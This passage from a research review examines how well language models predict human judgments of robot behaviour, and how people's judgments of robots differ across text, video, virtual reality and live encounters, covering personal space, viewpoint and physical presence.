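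In a second experiment, Zhang and Soh used the GPT-3.5 variant to predict, from text, how much people would trust a robot at each step of a task, and planned the robot's actions from those predictions. Participants watched recorded clips of a robot arm handing over dirty utensils. Before each handover, they chose whether to let it go ahead or take the utensil themselves. They didn't know that the robot would always drop the knife. The plan had the robot fumble the scissors on purpose if people had let it pass the first two utensils. Under this plan, 9 of 32 participants let it pass the knife, compared with 21 of 33 under a plan that didn't account for trust.

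Predictions from text were therefore good enough to change what viewers did. The predictions were wrong for five participants who had taken the egg whisk themselves. The model, which had only the names of the utensils, predicted that these people wouldn't trust the robot with the knife either, but they did. They explained that the knife's handle was like that of the spatula, which the robot had already passed without trouble, while the whisk's handle was shorter and looked harder to grip.

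### Newer tests with images and video

Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, compared text and images more directly. They used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to write 30 short stories about five norms, such as knocking before entering and keeping one's place in line, and to turn each story into a four-panel comic strip. Five models then answered the same eight questions about every story and strip, such as whether someone had violated the norm and whether anyone scolded the violator. On average, the models answered 95% of the questions correctly for the stories and 84% for the strips. GPT-4o did best, with 3 wrong answers out of 240 for the stories and 18 out of 240 for the strips.

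The drawings may explain some of that gap. Two of the researchers wrote the answer key, and two outside readers, who each checked one norm, agreed with it slightly less often on the strips (96% for both norms) than on the stories (100% and 98%). A few strips could also be read as being about a different norm. All the characters are people, not robots, so the test measures recognition of violations in pictures.

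Che, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *RobotEQ-Video*, collected more than 2,000 short videos from the point of view of a robot that has to decide what to do. Of these, 818 are real and the rest are computer-generated. For each video they wrote several candidate actions, and four annotators watched the video and judged whether each action would be proper. The researchers kept only the actions on which the annotators largely agreed, then gave those actions and the videos to 48 models.

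The best model, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored 79.5 on a combined measure of agreement, compared with 73.2 for GPT-4o and 86.9 for the average human. The human score may be somewhat too high, since it appears to come from the same annotators whose votes set the correct answers. The test also left out disputed actions, which made it easier than ordinary life, where a robot can't avoid them.

GPT-4o rejected about nine in ten of the improper actions but approved only six in ten of the proper ones. GPT-5.6-Luna approved 74% of the proper ones. These models are too strict toward robots, whereas the earlier GPT models in the 16-video experiment were too generous, though part of the difference must come from the change of task. A developer therefore can't estimate a model's bias on one set of robot scenes and subtract it from the model's judgments on another.

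Che and colleagues also checked how much people rely on seeing the scene. Annotators who had only the written action did worse than those who also saw a still image, and a video helped more than a still. Models depend on visual details too. One vision-language model did better when the researchers added a written account of the details in the video to its input. In a smaller trial on 400 videos, they used a video generator to show what might happen if the robot went ahead. Giving the models this video along with the original clip also improved their judgments. This method lets the model see an invented execution before the robot has moved.

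People in this benchmark saw a real or generated scene and read a description of the action. They never saw the robot act, so they too could not tell whether it carried out the action gently or clumsily.

*Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents 403 recordings of people talking with Jibo, a small tabletop robot, many of them made in homes and student dormitories. Three trained students watched the recordings, marked the moments when the robot made a social error or showed social competence, and explained why. In one recording, the user leaves the room and Jibo continues its face recognition anyway. When more than one student labeled the same moment, they agreed 91% of the time. Lee and colleagues used this material to test 18 models on eight tasks. No model did well on all eight, and people did far better on the same tasks.

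Weiner and Korpan (2026), in *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, ran part of the same benchmark with Gemini Robotics-ER 2.0, a Google model specialized for robots. The model had to label each segment as containing an error, a show of competence or neither. It was right 29.6% of the time from the transcript alone and 31.1% with a video frame added. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Weiner and Korpan report that the model tended to label segments as showing competence when the annotators had marked nothing. These results are preliminary and come from one of the dataset's three parts, but they are far below the scores in the 80s and 90s that models reach on written norms.

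### Whether the gap between text and images has narrowed

Four of these studies tested the same model with and without images. In the first two tests in the table, images replaced a written account. The SHREC tests, which Lee and colleagues ran with GPT-4o-mini and Weiner and Korpan ran with Gemini Robotics-ER, added images to a transcript. "Attributes" is the task of naming which aspect of the interaction, such as engagement or intention, made a moment good or bad.

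| Test | Model | Text only | With images |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the robot should do next (rank correlation) | GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Norm stories (accuracy) | GPT-4o | 98.8% | 92.5% |
| Norm stories (accuracy) | Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 76.7% |
| SHREC, errors and competence (accuracy) | GPT-4o-mini | 26% | 20% |
| SHREC, errors and competence (accuracy) | Gemini Robotics-ER | 29.6% | 31.1% |
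| SHREC, attributes (accuracy) | GPT-4o-mini | 41% | 42% |
| SHREC, attributes (accuracy) | Gemini Robotics-ER | 38.2% | 34.2% |

Text has a clear advantage over images in the first three rows and no consistent one in the last four, probably because the kind of text differed. The robot descriptions and norm stories were accounts of what happened, with the relevant events already picked out. A transcript contains only what the parties said, so it doesn't show that a user walked out silently. The advantage of text over images may therefore come largely from someone having already selected the relevant events. The low scores on SHREC make this less certain, because a bad input can't lower a model's accuracy much when the model is already close to guessing.

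Models have become better at judging filmed scenes. On *RobotEQ-Video*, GPT-4o is 13.7 points behind people and GPT-5.6-Luna is 7.4 points behind, so newer models have closed almost half the gap. A current model would probably describe more than half of the 16 robot videos correctly, especially if it saw more than one frame every three seconds. But nobody seems to have rerun that experiment, and the newer tests don't replace it. The characters in the comic strips are human, the robot in *RobotEQ-Video* acts only in words, and Jibo has neither wheels nor arms. None of these tests shows a robot driving too close to someone, which is what GPT-4 overlooked in 2024. Models have probably moved closer to people in recognizing what kind of situation a scene shows, but these tests don't measure how well they notice the way a robot moves through it.

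### People who met the robot

The participants so far were looking at screens. Two other studies used encounters in which people shared a room with the machine.

Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, put a wheeled trash barrel in a university café for five days. A researcher posing as a student with a laptop steered it by remote control and sometimes made it intrusive on purpose, approaching people from behind or interrupting them. Someone threw trash into it in 42 of its 106 approaches.

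The researchers later replayed 30 of these encounters to a two-stage system. A simple detector picked out moments when someone glanced at the robot or it came within 1.2 meters of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model, then described the person's behavior and chose whether the robot should approach, leave or keep probing. For moments detected by a glance, an expert judged 60% of the descriptions and 73% to 74% of the chosen actions correct. For moments detected by distance, 14 of 17 were correct.

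This approach requires less of the model than prediction does, because the robot only has to be able to tell from people's faces and posture, once it is on its way, whether they mind. The model often chose well even when its description was wrong, though some of that must be luck, since it had only three actions to choose from. The model was also compared with one expert's reading of the recordings, not with the visitors' own opinions of being approached from behind.

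In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026), 25 older adults had each talked with a robot head called Furhat for about seven minutes and then rated how satisfying, enjoyable, interesting and strange the conversation had been. Five language models, in the role of the robot, read the transcripts and estimated the same ratings. The five models' estimates of enjoyment correlated with people's ratings at 0.46 to 0.72. With 25 people, even the highest correlation has a confidence interval of about 0.45 to 0.87.

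The researchers measured comfort by reversing the strangeness ratings. For this measure, the correlations were negative for all five models, from −0.44 to −0.67. Lockwood and colleagues conclude that the models rated conversations as comfortable because they were lively. This is plausible, since someone can enjoy talking with a robot head and still find the experience odd throughout.

As a check, the researchers had the models rate artificial conversations that ranged from hostile to happy. The strangeness score moved in the opposite direction from the other four items, and the researchers count this as a repetition of the failure. But one would expect strangeness to fall as a conversation gets friendlier, so this check can't rule out that the scales for people and models ran in opposite directions.

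The error in the models' average rating is more certain. People's average was 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, which would still be 3 if the scale were reversed, and the models were 0.92 points too high. Four members of the laboratory later talked with a small humanoid robot running Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average they rated the strangeness of the conversation 3.5, while the model rated it 1.25. Four people are very few, but in both cases the models underestimated how strange people find talking to a robot, which one would expect a transcript to leave out.

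These models rated whole conversations after they took place. No published study appears to have correlated a language model's ratings of written robot actions with ratings from people who were in the room when a robot performed the same actions. The 16-video experiment has suitable written descriptions, but its participants watched on a screen and answered a different question. Participants were present for the Furhat conversations, but nobody had described any of the actions beforehand.

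Researchers already ask people to rate how robots move, so the human half of such a comparison is feasible. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation Robots* (2026) presents a statistical model that predicts how competent people find a moving robot and what they think it intends, and uses the predictions to find better ways for the robot to move. In an online test, the changes raised the perceived competence of poorly rated behavior by 83%. To include a language model in the comparison, someone would have to describe each robot's behavior in writing and decide how much of its movement to include.

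## Whether people judge the same robot alike in text, on video and in person

A language model that predicts readers' ratings perfectly helps a robot developer only if readers judge an action much as people do when they see it. Researchers can test this by presenting the same robot in different media and comparing people's answers. The results matter for robotics generally, because much research on attitudes toward robots relies on people who have never met one. According to *Robots in Eldercare*, the vast majority of studies on older people's views of care robots introduced the robot with photographs or video clips.

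### Text against richer media

Few comparisons include text. In *Effect of scenario media on human-robot interaction evaluation*, Xu, Ng and colleagues (2012) ran a controlled experiment in which people evaluated social robots from a text, a video or a live interaction. Xu, Ng and colleagues (2013) studied older adults in *Effect of scenario media on elder adults' evaluation of human-robot interaction*, keeping the content of the scenarios similar across the three media. The medium affected several aspects of people's acceptance of the robots. The team later added interactive video and again found that older adults' attitudes depended on the medium.

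People who saw the robot in a more realistic medium also pointed out more design problems and suggested more changes. This is unsurprising, because someone who only reads "the robot reminds her to take her pills" can't object to the robot's volume or screen height. Readers may not always judge the robot too favorably, though, since some may imagine a worse robot than the real one.

These experiments show that reading about a robot instead of seeing it can affect how people judge it. But they measured people's acceptance of the robot as a whole. A reader and a viewer could disagree about whether they want a care robot and still agree that it should knock before entering. Evidence about particular actions comes mostly from comparisons of video with live encounters.

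### Which way a robot should approach

Woods, Walters and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods*, seated 15 people one at a time in an armchair in a mock living room. A robot brought each of them a TV remote from the front, the left and the right. The same people also watched videos of an actor in the chair, filmed partly from the actor's point of view. Half started with the live robot and half with the videos.

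The researchers had expected people to prefer the front, because people could then see the robot the whole time, but this was wrong both live and on video. Of the 13 people in the comparison of least preferred directions, 10 liked the front least in both media.

The results for the most preferred direction are more complicated. The percentages that Woods and colleagues report correspond to the following numbers of people:

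| Preferred live | Right on video | Left on video | Front on video | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Left | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Front | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | 7 | 6 | 1 | 14 |

Six of the 14 people changed their preference between the live robot and the video, but the changes cancelled out in the totals. In both media, seven people preferred the right, six the left and one the front. Woods and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to weak preferences between left and right, which is plausible, since four of the six people switched between those two.

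Chance also explains much of the agreement. If people's live and video choices had been unrelated, about 6 of the 14 would still have matched, and 8 did. For the least preferred direction, 11 of 13 people (85%) gave the same answer twice, but almost everyone chose the front, so nearly 10 would have matched by chance.

Judgments of speed matched better across the two media. When asked whether the robot was too slow, about right or too fast, 13 of the 15 people gave the same answer for both, when chance would produce about 7 matches. Agreement on the robot's stopping distance ranged from 60% to 80%, depending on the direction. Some people had stretched out their legs, so the robot's safety mechanism stopped it at their feet, too far away to hand over the remote, which a video of an actor can't reproduce.

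All of these figures have two limitations. People who had just judged the robot in one medium could remember their answers when they judged it in the other, which would raise the agreement. And 11 of the 15 people were artificial intelligence students or computer science researchers.

*Methodological Issues in HRI* (Woods, Walters and colleagues, 2006), a larger follow-up with 42 participants, covered four situations: sitting in the open, sitting at a table, standing in the open and standing against a wall. Live and video results were again largely similar. In both, people strongly disliked the robot approaching directly from the front, especially when they were seated or had their back to a wall, and preferred it to come from the front left or front right.

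People standing against the wall rated three directions of approach in the same order of comfort, on average, live and on video. On a scale from 1 to 5, the front approach averaged 3.33 live and 3.62 on video, the front left 4.05 and 4.14, and the front right 4.19 and 4.29. The video ratings were all slightly higher, but none of the differences between live and video was statistically significant. Efficiency ratings were less consistent. People seated at a table found all five directions about equally efficient when the robot approached them in person, but on video they rated the three approaches from the front as more efficient than the two from behind.

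Although these trials are old and small, they are relevant to written scenarios because a single description, such as "the robot brings her a snack", covers all the approach directions. People who watched the videos could tell the directions apart and mostly ranked them as they did in person. No participant rated a more detailed description, such as "the robot comes straight at her from the front". Readers of that sentence might have ranked the directions as the viewers did, or they might have made the same mistake as the researchers.

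In *Evaluating the Behaviour of Domestic Robots Using Video-Based Studies*, Walters, Lohse and colleagues took these results as support for using video in early testing, and showed recordings of a household robot to 233 people in Germany, Britain and Sweden. They expected video to become less suitable the more a person and a robot respond to each other. There was little such interaction in the approach trials, where the person sat or stood still and the robot followed a fixed path.

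### When a study finds no difference

Researchers have more often compared people's general impressions of a robot across media. Mara, Stein and colleagues (2021), in *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality*, mention a review of 65 experiments on robots' physical and virtual bodies. Only six of those experiments compared a live robot with a video of the same robot, and their results were inconclusive.

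Mara and colleagues' own experiment is unusually well controlled. In an Austrian museum, 120 people watched a scene, about four and a half minutes long, in which Roboy, a child-sized humanoid robot, talked with an actor about his appointments and a birthday present for his mother. A hidden technician operated the robot so that it followed the same script each time. One group watched live, and the others watched a recording on an ordinary screen, on a 3D screen or in a virtual reality headset. The researchers placed the cameras where the live audience sat, so everyone had the same viewpoint.

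The medium affected immediacy, the feeling that Roboy was within reach and that one was in the middle of the scene. On a scale from 1 to 7, immediacy averaged 4.88 live, 4.48 in virtual reality, 3.86 in 3D and 3.43 in 2D. People also found the robot more humanlike live (3.53) than in virtual reality (2.91), with 2D and 3D in between. Virtual reality was thus closest to the live robot in immediacy but furthest from it in how humanlike the robot seemed. The researchers found no significant differences in how eerie or likable people found Roboy, or in whether they would buy such a robot.

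Mara and colleagues tentatively conclude that the medium doesn't substantially change how people evaluate a humanoid robot. They also warn that their experiment could only detect medium to large effects. It had an 80% chance of detecting an effect that accounted for about 9% of the variation in answers. In the data, the medium accounted for about 5% of the variation in eeriness and 2% for the other two measures, so real effects of this size could easily have been missed.

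Purchase intentions correlated with immediacy at 0.31, and immediacy was about one standard deviation higher live than in 2D. If immediacy itself makes people keener to buy the robot, purchase intentions should have been about 0.3 standard deviations higher in the live group. With roughly 30 people in each group, the experiment had only about a one in five chance of detecting a difference of that size.

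Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme (2023), in *Virtual reality check*, had even fewer participants. A wheeled robot guided 30 people around a small gallery with five paintings, either in reality, in virtual reality or on a screen with a gamepad. Neither trust nor engagement differed significantly between the settings, but average engagement on a 7-point scale was 5.20 in the real gallery, 5.21 in virtual reality and 4.56 on the screen. With about ten people per setting, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the real gallery and the screen runs from roughly 0.3 points in favor of the screen to 1.6 points in favor of the real gallery, so the data are compatible with no difference or quite a large one.

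Participants' behavior differed more across the three settings than what they said. On the way to the first painting, they followed the robot at an average distance of 0.74 meters in the real gallery, 0.98 in virtual reality and 1.98 on the screen. Plomin and colleagues had planned to treat distance as a sign of trust, but inexperience with the gamepad is a simpler explanation. The six screen participants who had never used one stayed 2.24 meters behind the robot, compared with 1.58 for the other four. The gap between the screen and the real gallery also shrank with practice, from 0.87 meters at the first painting to 0.12 at the fifth. Changing the medium often changes the controls too, and researchers can mistake inexperience with the controls for an opinion about the robot.

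In *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings*, Hümmer, Riedelbauch and Henrich (2024) had 29 participants assemble objects with a robot arm, either in the laboratory or in a browser simulation. Dragging parts with a mouse was faster than moving them by hand, so the researchers added a traffic light in advance to hold participants back and keep their pace relative to the robot the same in both settings. Participants in the two settings then chose similar assembly strategies and perceived the situation similarly. Hümmer and colleagues also cite Babel and colleagues among researchers who got consistent results from running a robot study both in the laboratory and online.

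Hümmer and colleagues point out that their experiment, unlike most, had to show the absence of a difference. A nonsignificant result isn't enough for that. Researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. If half a point on Plomin and colleagues' engagement scale mattered, their confidence interval would be much too wide to rule it out.

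### A robot guide, live and through someone else's camera

Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot*, give the most detailed comparison. They divided 160 people into four groups of 40. The first group wore chest cameras and met a wheeled robot in a laboratory full of obstacles. The second group watched recordings of those sessions. The third group steered a figure through a simulated copy of the laboratory, and the fourth watched recordings from the simulation. Each viewer saw a single person's session, so the robot's path and speed were the same for both of them.

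Every participant experienced or watched two tasks. One was a following task, in which the person walked behind the robot along a set path. The other was an art task with a story about stolen paintings. The robot led the person to a picture, used its screen to ask them to count certain objects in it, then moved away to wait. When the person left the picture, the robot came to meet them and led them to the next one. After each task, participants rated the robot's competence and discomfort from 1 to 7, thinking about how it had moved. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how well it processed social information, such as people's emotions and thoughts.

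In the task that involved following the robot, people who watched the real robot on video rated its competence at 5.05 on average, while those who walked behind it rated it at 4.65. In the art task, those who took part, in the laboratory or the simulation, gave a higher average (5.56) than those who watched either kind of video (5.20). Tsoi and colleagues don't report a separate art-task average for the video of the real robot, but their other figures imply about 5.29, compared with 5.59 in person.

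The researchers suggest that their results differ from those of an earlier experiment partly because the art task was more complex. In the earlier experiment, people only followed a robot, and those who saw it on video found it more competent than did those who met it in an interactive simulation. Walters and colleagues' warning about interaction may also apply here. Participants who turned away from a painting and saw the robot set off toward them could take this as a response to their own movement, while video viewers only saw a robot driving toward a camera.

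Discomfort in the art task averaged 2.06 live and 1.71 on video. The difference was marginal (p = 0.06) and could be due to chance, but it matches the direction of an earlier experiment cited by Mara and colleagues, in which a recorded agent seemed less uncanny than the same agent in the room. In the following task, the only notable difference in discomfort was that the live robot seemed less discomforting (2.17) than the video of the simulation (2.47).

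Tsoi and colleagues describe most of these effects as small or very small. They report a difference in discomfort between live and video of 0.21 standard deviations, but their averages and standard errors imply about twice that. With 40 people per group and a standard error of 0.13, the standard deviation is about 0.82, so the difference of 0.35 points is 0.43 standard deviations. That is still below 0.5, the conventional threshold for a medium effect.

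In both tasks, people rated the robot's understanding of social information about 0.3 points higher in the simulation than in reality. In the following task, people who met the simulated robot rated it 2.60, compared with 2.11 for the live robot. Tsoi and colleagues recommend interactive simulation over video because ratings of competence and discomfort didn't differ significantly between the live group and people who took part in the simulation. For ratings of social understanding, however, the simulation was a worse substitute than video. People also reported more effort when they watched the real tasks than when they took part in them (3.05 compared with 1.98 on a 7-point scale).

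The medium may not be responsible for all of these differences. Tsoi and colleagues recruited the live group locally, through flyers and word of mouth, and the other three groups through an online platform. The groups may have differed in other ways, such as how patient they were with slow machines. The videos also had no sound, so only the live group heard the robot's motors. Seeing a robot through a chest camera also differs from having it next to one's own body, even when the path is identical.

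### What an average can hide

Most of these studies compare the average rating of a single robot or scene between media, so they test whether people rate it higher or lower in one medium than in another. They can't test whether people rank actions in the same order across media, because that requires several actions in each medium. As the table shows, people compared few behaviors.

| Study | Media | Main judgments | Robot behaviors in each medium |
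|---|---|---|---|
| Woods and colleagues, pilot | Live, video | Preferred direction, comfort, speed, distance | 3 approach directions |
| *Methodological Issues in HRI* | Live, video | Comfort, efficiency | 3 to 5 approach directions per situation |
| Mara and colleagues | Live, virtual reality, 3D, 2D | Immediacy, eeriness, liking, purchase intention | 1 conversation |
| Plomin and colleagues | Live, virtual reality, screen | Engagement, trust | 1 guided tour |
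| Tsoi and colleagues | Live, simulation, videos of both | Competence, discomfort, social abilities | 2 tasks |

Two groups can give a robot's actions the same average rating but rank them in opposite orders. Suppose that people who meet a robot rate four of its actions 8, 6, 4 and 2, and people who watch videos of the same actions rate them 2, 4, 6 and 8. Both averages are 5, so a comparison of averages would find no effect of the medium. Real people are unlikely to reverse the whole order, but the comparison would also miss smaller changes in order that leave the average unchanged. The averages can also differ while the order stays the same.

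Tsoi and colleagues' two tasks hint at what a test of order might find. People rated the robot as more competent in the art task than in the following task both live and on video, but the gap was 0.94 points live and only about 0.24 on video. A researcher who used only the videos would get the order right but would think the tasks hardly differed. If more tasks were compared, those separated by gaps this small could easily switch order. Everyone did the following task first, so part of the live gap may come from people getting used to the robot.

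The same data could support a better test. The robot steered itself, so its movements presumably varied a little between the 40 live sessions. Each session was rated by one person who was there and another who watched the recording, and the correlation between these ratings would indicate whether the runs that seemed clumsy in person also seemed clumsy on video. Tsoi and colleagues accounted for the pairing in their statistical model but report only group averages. With one rater of each kind per session, the correlation would be noisy, although several more people could still rate each recording.

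Only some of the judgments in these studies have much to do with norms. The most relevant are about approach directions and stopping distances, because they concern what the robot should do near a person. But people said what they preferred for themselves, which doesn't settle whether they would demand the same of every robot, as a norm requires. Discomfort may be a sign that the robot has broken a norm, but in Tsoi and colleagues' study it was a quality that people associated with the robot, perhaps because of its looks as well as its driving.

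Competence, eeriness, liking and purchase intention are impressions of the robot. They can change even if people's views of what is appropriate don't, and rude behavior can leave them unaffected. A visitor may find a robot that leads the way to a painting very competent and still object that it crossed someone else's line of sight.

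## Distance, viewpoint and sharing a room with the robot

A robot crossing a gallery can block one visitor's view of a painting while another visitor, on the far side of the room, hardly notices it. Comparisons of live robots with video provide little evidence about how a person's position affects their judgment, because the better ones deliberately gave everyone the same view. Other experiments have varied the judge's position, most simply by changing the distance to the robot.

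### Personal space

Personal space is the area around a person where someone else's presence causes discomfort unless that presence suits the situation. The anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into intimate (up to 45 cm), personal (45 to 120 cm), social (120 to 350 cm) and public (beyond 350 cm) zones. He based these distances on interviews and on observations of how people behave around other people, and he acknowledged that they vary between cultures and individuals.

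To study personal space with robots, researchers often have people stop an approaching robot and then measure how far away it is. Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026), in *CALM*, had a humanoid robot 1.18 meters tall walk toward 41 seated people, who pressed a mouse button to stop it at the closest distance they found comfortable. With its arms hanging down, the robot stopped on average 62 centimeters away in a narrow room and 66 in a wide one, measured from the center of the robot to the center of the chair. With its arms stretched out in front, it stopped on average 98 centimeters away in both rooms. The arms reached 45 centimeters forward, but people stopped the robot only 31 to 36 centimeters farther away, so its hands ended up closer to them than its chest had been with the arms down.

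People varied widely around these averages. The robot would have to stop 88 centimeters away with its arms down, and 147 centimeters away with its arms out, to be early enough for four out of five of them.

After each approach, the participants also answered five questions, which the researchers combined into a comfort score from 1 to 7. Participants stopped the robot a third of a meter farther away when its arms were out than when they were down, but the comfort score was still lower, at 3.0 compared with about 4.2. People therefore did not always stop the robot at the same level of discomfort, so stopping distance and comfort are different measures of the encounter.

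The other common method is to fix the distance and ask for a rating. In *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* (2021), Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues had the humanoid robot Pepper drive past 20 people who stood still. It passed in front of them, behind them or on either side, with 50, 70 or 90 centimeters between its center and theirs. For a second group of 21 people, a broader transport robot made the same passes, each 10 centimeters farther away. After each pass, people rated their comfort from 1 to 7.

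The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings for each side:

C = 1 + a(1 − e^(−d²/2σ²))

Here C is comfort, d is distance, a determines how far comfort can rise above its minimum of 1, and σ determines how much distance that takes. For Pepper passing in front, a was 6.15 and σ was 41.5 centimeters, which gives a comfort of 4.2 at 50 centimeters and 6.6 at 90. For passing behind, a was 3.92 and σ was 35.7 centimeters, so comfort rises only from 3.5 to 4.8 over the same distances. According to these curves, passing behind someone at 90 centimeters is about as comfortable as passing in front at 57. The transport robot showed the same pattern, but with a smaller difference between front and back.

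Some participants said they heard the robot behind them, and even felt the floor vibrate, but could not see where it was going. In the example of a robot that passes behind someone at a desk, the person at the desk likewise has to guess where the robot is, whereas someone who reads the sentence or watches a video can easily locate it.

People seem to prefer having a robot in front of them only when it is passing. In *Investigating the Proxemics Shape in Social Navigation*, people wanted more distance when a robot approached them from the front than from behind, and Woods and colleagues also found that people disliked a robot coming straight at them. This may be because people can see that a robot crossing in front of them is going elsewhere, while one heading toward them still has to stop.

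### The same path from three places

In *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) had 24 people judge the same robot paths from three viewpoints. In a virtual reality scene, two groups of three pedestrians walked toward each other while a wheeled robot made its way past them. Participants saw each path from above, from the position of the pedestrian nearest the robot, and from the position of the farthest pedestrian in the group. The robot passed the nearest pedestrian at 0.95 meters and the farthest at 2.53 meters.

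A standard planning method produced one path, and a method that had learned to navigate in simulation produced another. In a third version, the robot followed the learned path and also nodded at the participant. After each trial, people rated on a 7-point scale how sociable the robot was (warm, trustworthy, likeable, friendly) and how disturbing it was (scary, creepy, uncanny, weird). The table gives the average ratings.

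| Rating | Robot's behavior | From above | Farthest pedestrian | Nearest pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociability | Standard path | 3.90 | 3.96 | 3.15 |
| Sociability | Learned path | 3.99 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| Sociability | Learned path with nod | 3.99 | 4.71 | 4.48 |
| *Sociability* | *Average* | 3.96 | 4.22 | 3.71 |
| Disturbance | Standard path | 2.39 | 2.29 | 2.80 |
| Disturbance | Learned path | 2.31 | 1.92 | 2.51 |
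| Disturbance | Learned path with nod | 2.07 | 2.47 | 2.91 |
| *Disturbance* | *Average* | 2.26 | 2.23 | 2.74 |

On average, people found the robot more disturbing from the nearest pedestrian's place than from above (p = 0.04) or from the farthest pedestrian's place (p = 0.008). They found it more sociable from the farthest place than from the nearest (p < 0.001), but sociability ratings from above didn't differ significantly from either.

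When people judged disturbance, the view from above was an excellent substitute for the farthest pedestrian's view but a poor one for the nearest pedestrian's. A developer who tests a robot's path on an overhead display could therefore judge correctly how much it disturbs most people in the corridor but misjudge how much it disturbs the person the robot nearly touches.

The averages that Agrawal and colleagues compared appear to include the trials in which the robot nodded at the participant. The nod made no difference to the sociability ratings from above. Without those trials, the robot's movement is identical from every viewpoint, and ratings from the nearest pedestrian's viewpoint are about 0.6 points lower than those from above for sociability, but only about 0.3 points higher for disturbance. The nod may therefore be much of the reason the researchers concluded that disturbance, but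 not sociability, differs between these two viewpoints. They don't report tests for the two paths without a nod alone.

The nod raised sociability from 3.50 to 4.48 for the nearest pedestrian (p = 0.02) and from 4.00 to 4.71 for the farthest. The researchers write that the second increase was not significant, but their table of tests gives a p-value of 0.047. Disturbance rose slightly in both positions, though not significantly, so a robot can apparently seem friendlier without becoming less unsettling. The robot also slowed to 60% of its normal speed while it nodded, so the nod alone may not explain the increases in sociability.

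Agrawal and colleagues corrected for multiple testing when comparing viewpoints, but not when testing the nod or the paths. With the same correction, the nod's effect on sociability for the nearest pedestrian is still significant (p = 0.03). The sample is a more serious limitation, since 24 people with an average age of 27 can't represent the public. The study also used virtual reality instead of a physical robot, partly to exclude a robot's noise and the risk of a collision, and the researchers suspect that a real robot might draw stronger reactions.

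### Being in the room

Earlier experiments had tested physical presence more directly. In one, people moved books together with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. They greeted it and cooperated with it readily in both cases, but when it was in the room, they were more likely to carry out an unusual request and gave it more personal space. Adding three-dimensional information to the robot's gestures on the screen didn't remove the difference. People also rated the robot more positively in a questionnaire when it was present.

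The personal space result needs careful interpretation because people have less reason to stay clear of a robot on a screen, which can't bump into them. Responses to the unusual request are better evidence, since people could refuse it just as easily in either condition.

*The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, reports that robots were often more persuasive, made a better impression and helped people perform better when the robots were in the room than when they were on a screen. It attributes the difference to the robot's presence rather than its physical body, because people responded similarly to a filmed robot and an animated character. The survey assesses the direction of the effects but doesn't estimate their average size. Mara and colleagues' museum audience liked Roboy about equally live and on screen, but they only watched the robot talk to someone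 else. Presence may matter more to people who interact with the robot themselves.

In the book-moving experiment, people were more positive about the robot when it was in the room, but they also kept farther away from it.

People in the room can also hear the robot. When Gao and colleagues asked their 41 participants what had influenced their decision to stop the robot, 39 named its distance and 29 named its sound. Viewers of Tsoi and colleagues' silent videos had no sound to judge by, and neither do readers of most vignettes.

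Someone in the room may also have a say in what the robot does. In *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025) used red tape to mark the edge of a comfort zone about a meter from 20 seated people, and told them that no robot should cross it. The robot Pepper then had to come within about half a meter to scan a sheet of paper. In some trials it asked permission to cross the tape, and in others it crossed without asking. People trusted it more when they had control over the decision, but an explanation of why it had to come closer made no significant difference.

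This result also bears on stopping distances. A person who can stop the robot's approach at any moment by pressing a button would probably want more room from a robot that they can't stop. Neef, Zabel and colleagues (2023) similarly warn in *What Is Appropriate?* that distances chosen by people who control the robot have limited value for predicting reactions to one that moves on its own.

### Gaze and familiarity

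Distance also interacts with where the robot looks. Neggers and colleagues describe equilibrium theory, an idea from the 1960s that eye contact and closeness both make an encounter more intimate, so people compensate for more of one with less of the other. They cite an experiment in which people kept farther away from the front of a virtual human whose eyes followed them. People may respond to robots in a similar way. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which people stayed farther from a four-legged robot when it gazed at them. Equilibrium theory would also fit the head nod, which made the robot more sociable without making people more at ease, but Agrawal and colleagues have too little data to show this.

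Findings differ on whether a face makes people want more distance from a robot. Neef and colleagues had a tall robot with a screen pass people at 30 centimeters. The people judged this more appropriate when the screen showed a live human face than when it was blank. Earlier studies with sculpted robot faces had found the opposite.

The evidence on familiarity is thinner. Jafari and colleagues had 32 people each walk past a robot five times and rate their comfort from 1 to 5. The average was 3.84 on the first pass and 3.81 on the last. Comfort fell slightly among people who met the robot at a brisk walking pace and rose slightly among those who met it at twice that speed, but neither trend was significant. Five passes in a row are also weak evidence of how comfortable someone would be with a robot they meet every morning for a year.

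People's existing attitudes may matter more than a few minutes' practice. In Agrawal and colleagues' study, anxiety about interacting with robots accounted for 39% of the differences between participants' sociability ratings but had no detectable relation to their disturbance ratings. If that holds up in larger samples, disturbance ratings mainly reflect what the robot does, while sociability ratings also depend on the person judging.

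### When position made little difference

Some studies found that the judge's position hardly mattered. In *Investigating the Proxemics Shape*, people wanted the same distance from the robot whether they sat or stood. Gao and colleagues' participants found the narrow room slightly less comfortable, and 36 of the 41 felt more constrained by the robot there. However, the researchers detected no change in where participants stopped the robot.

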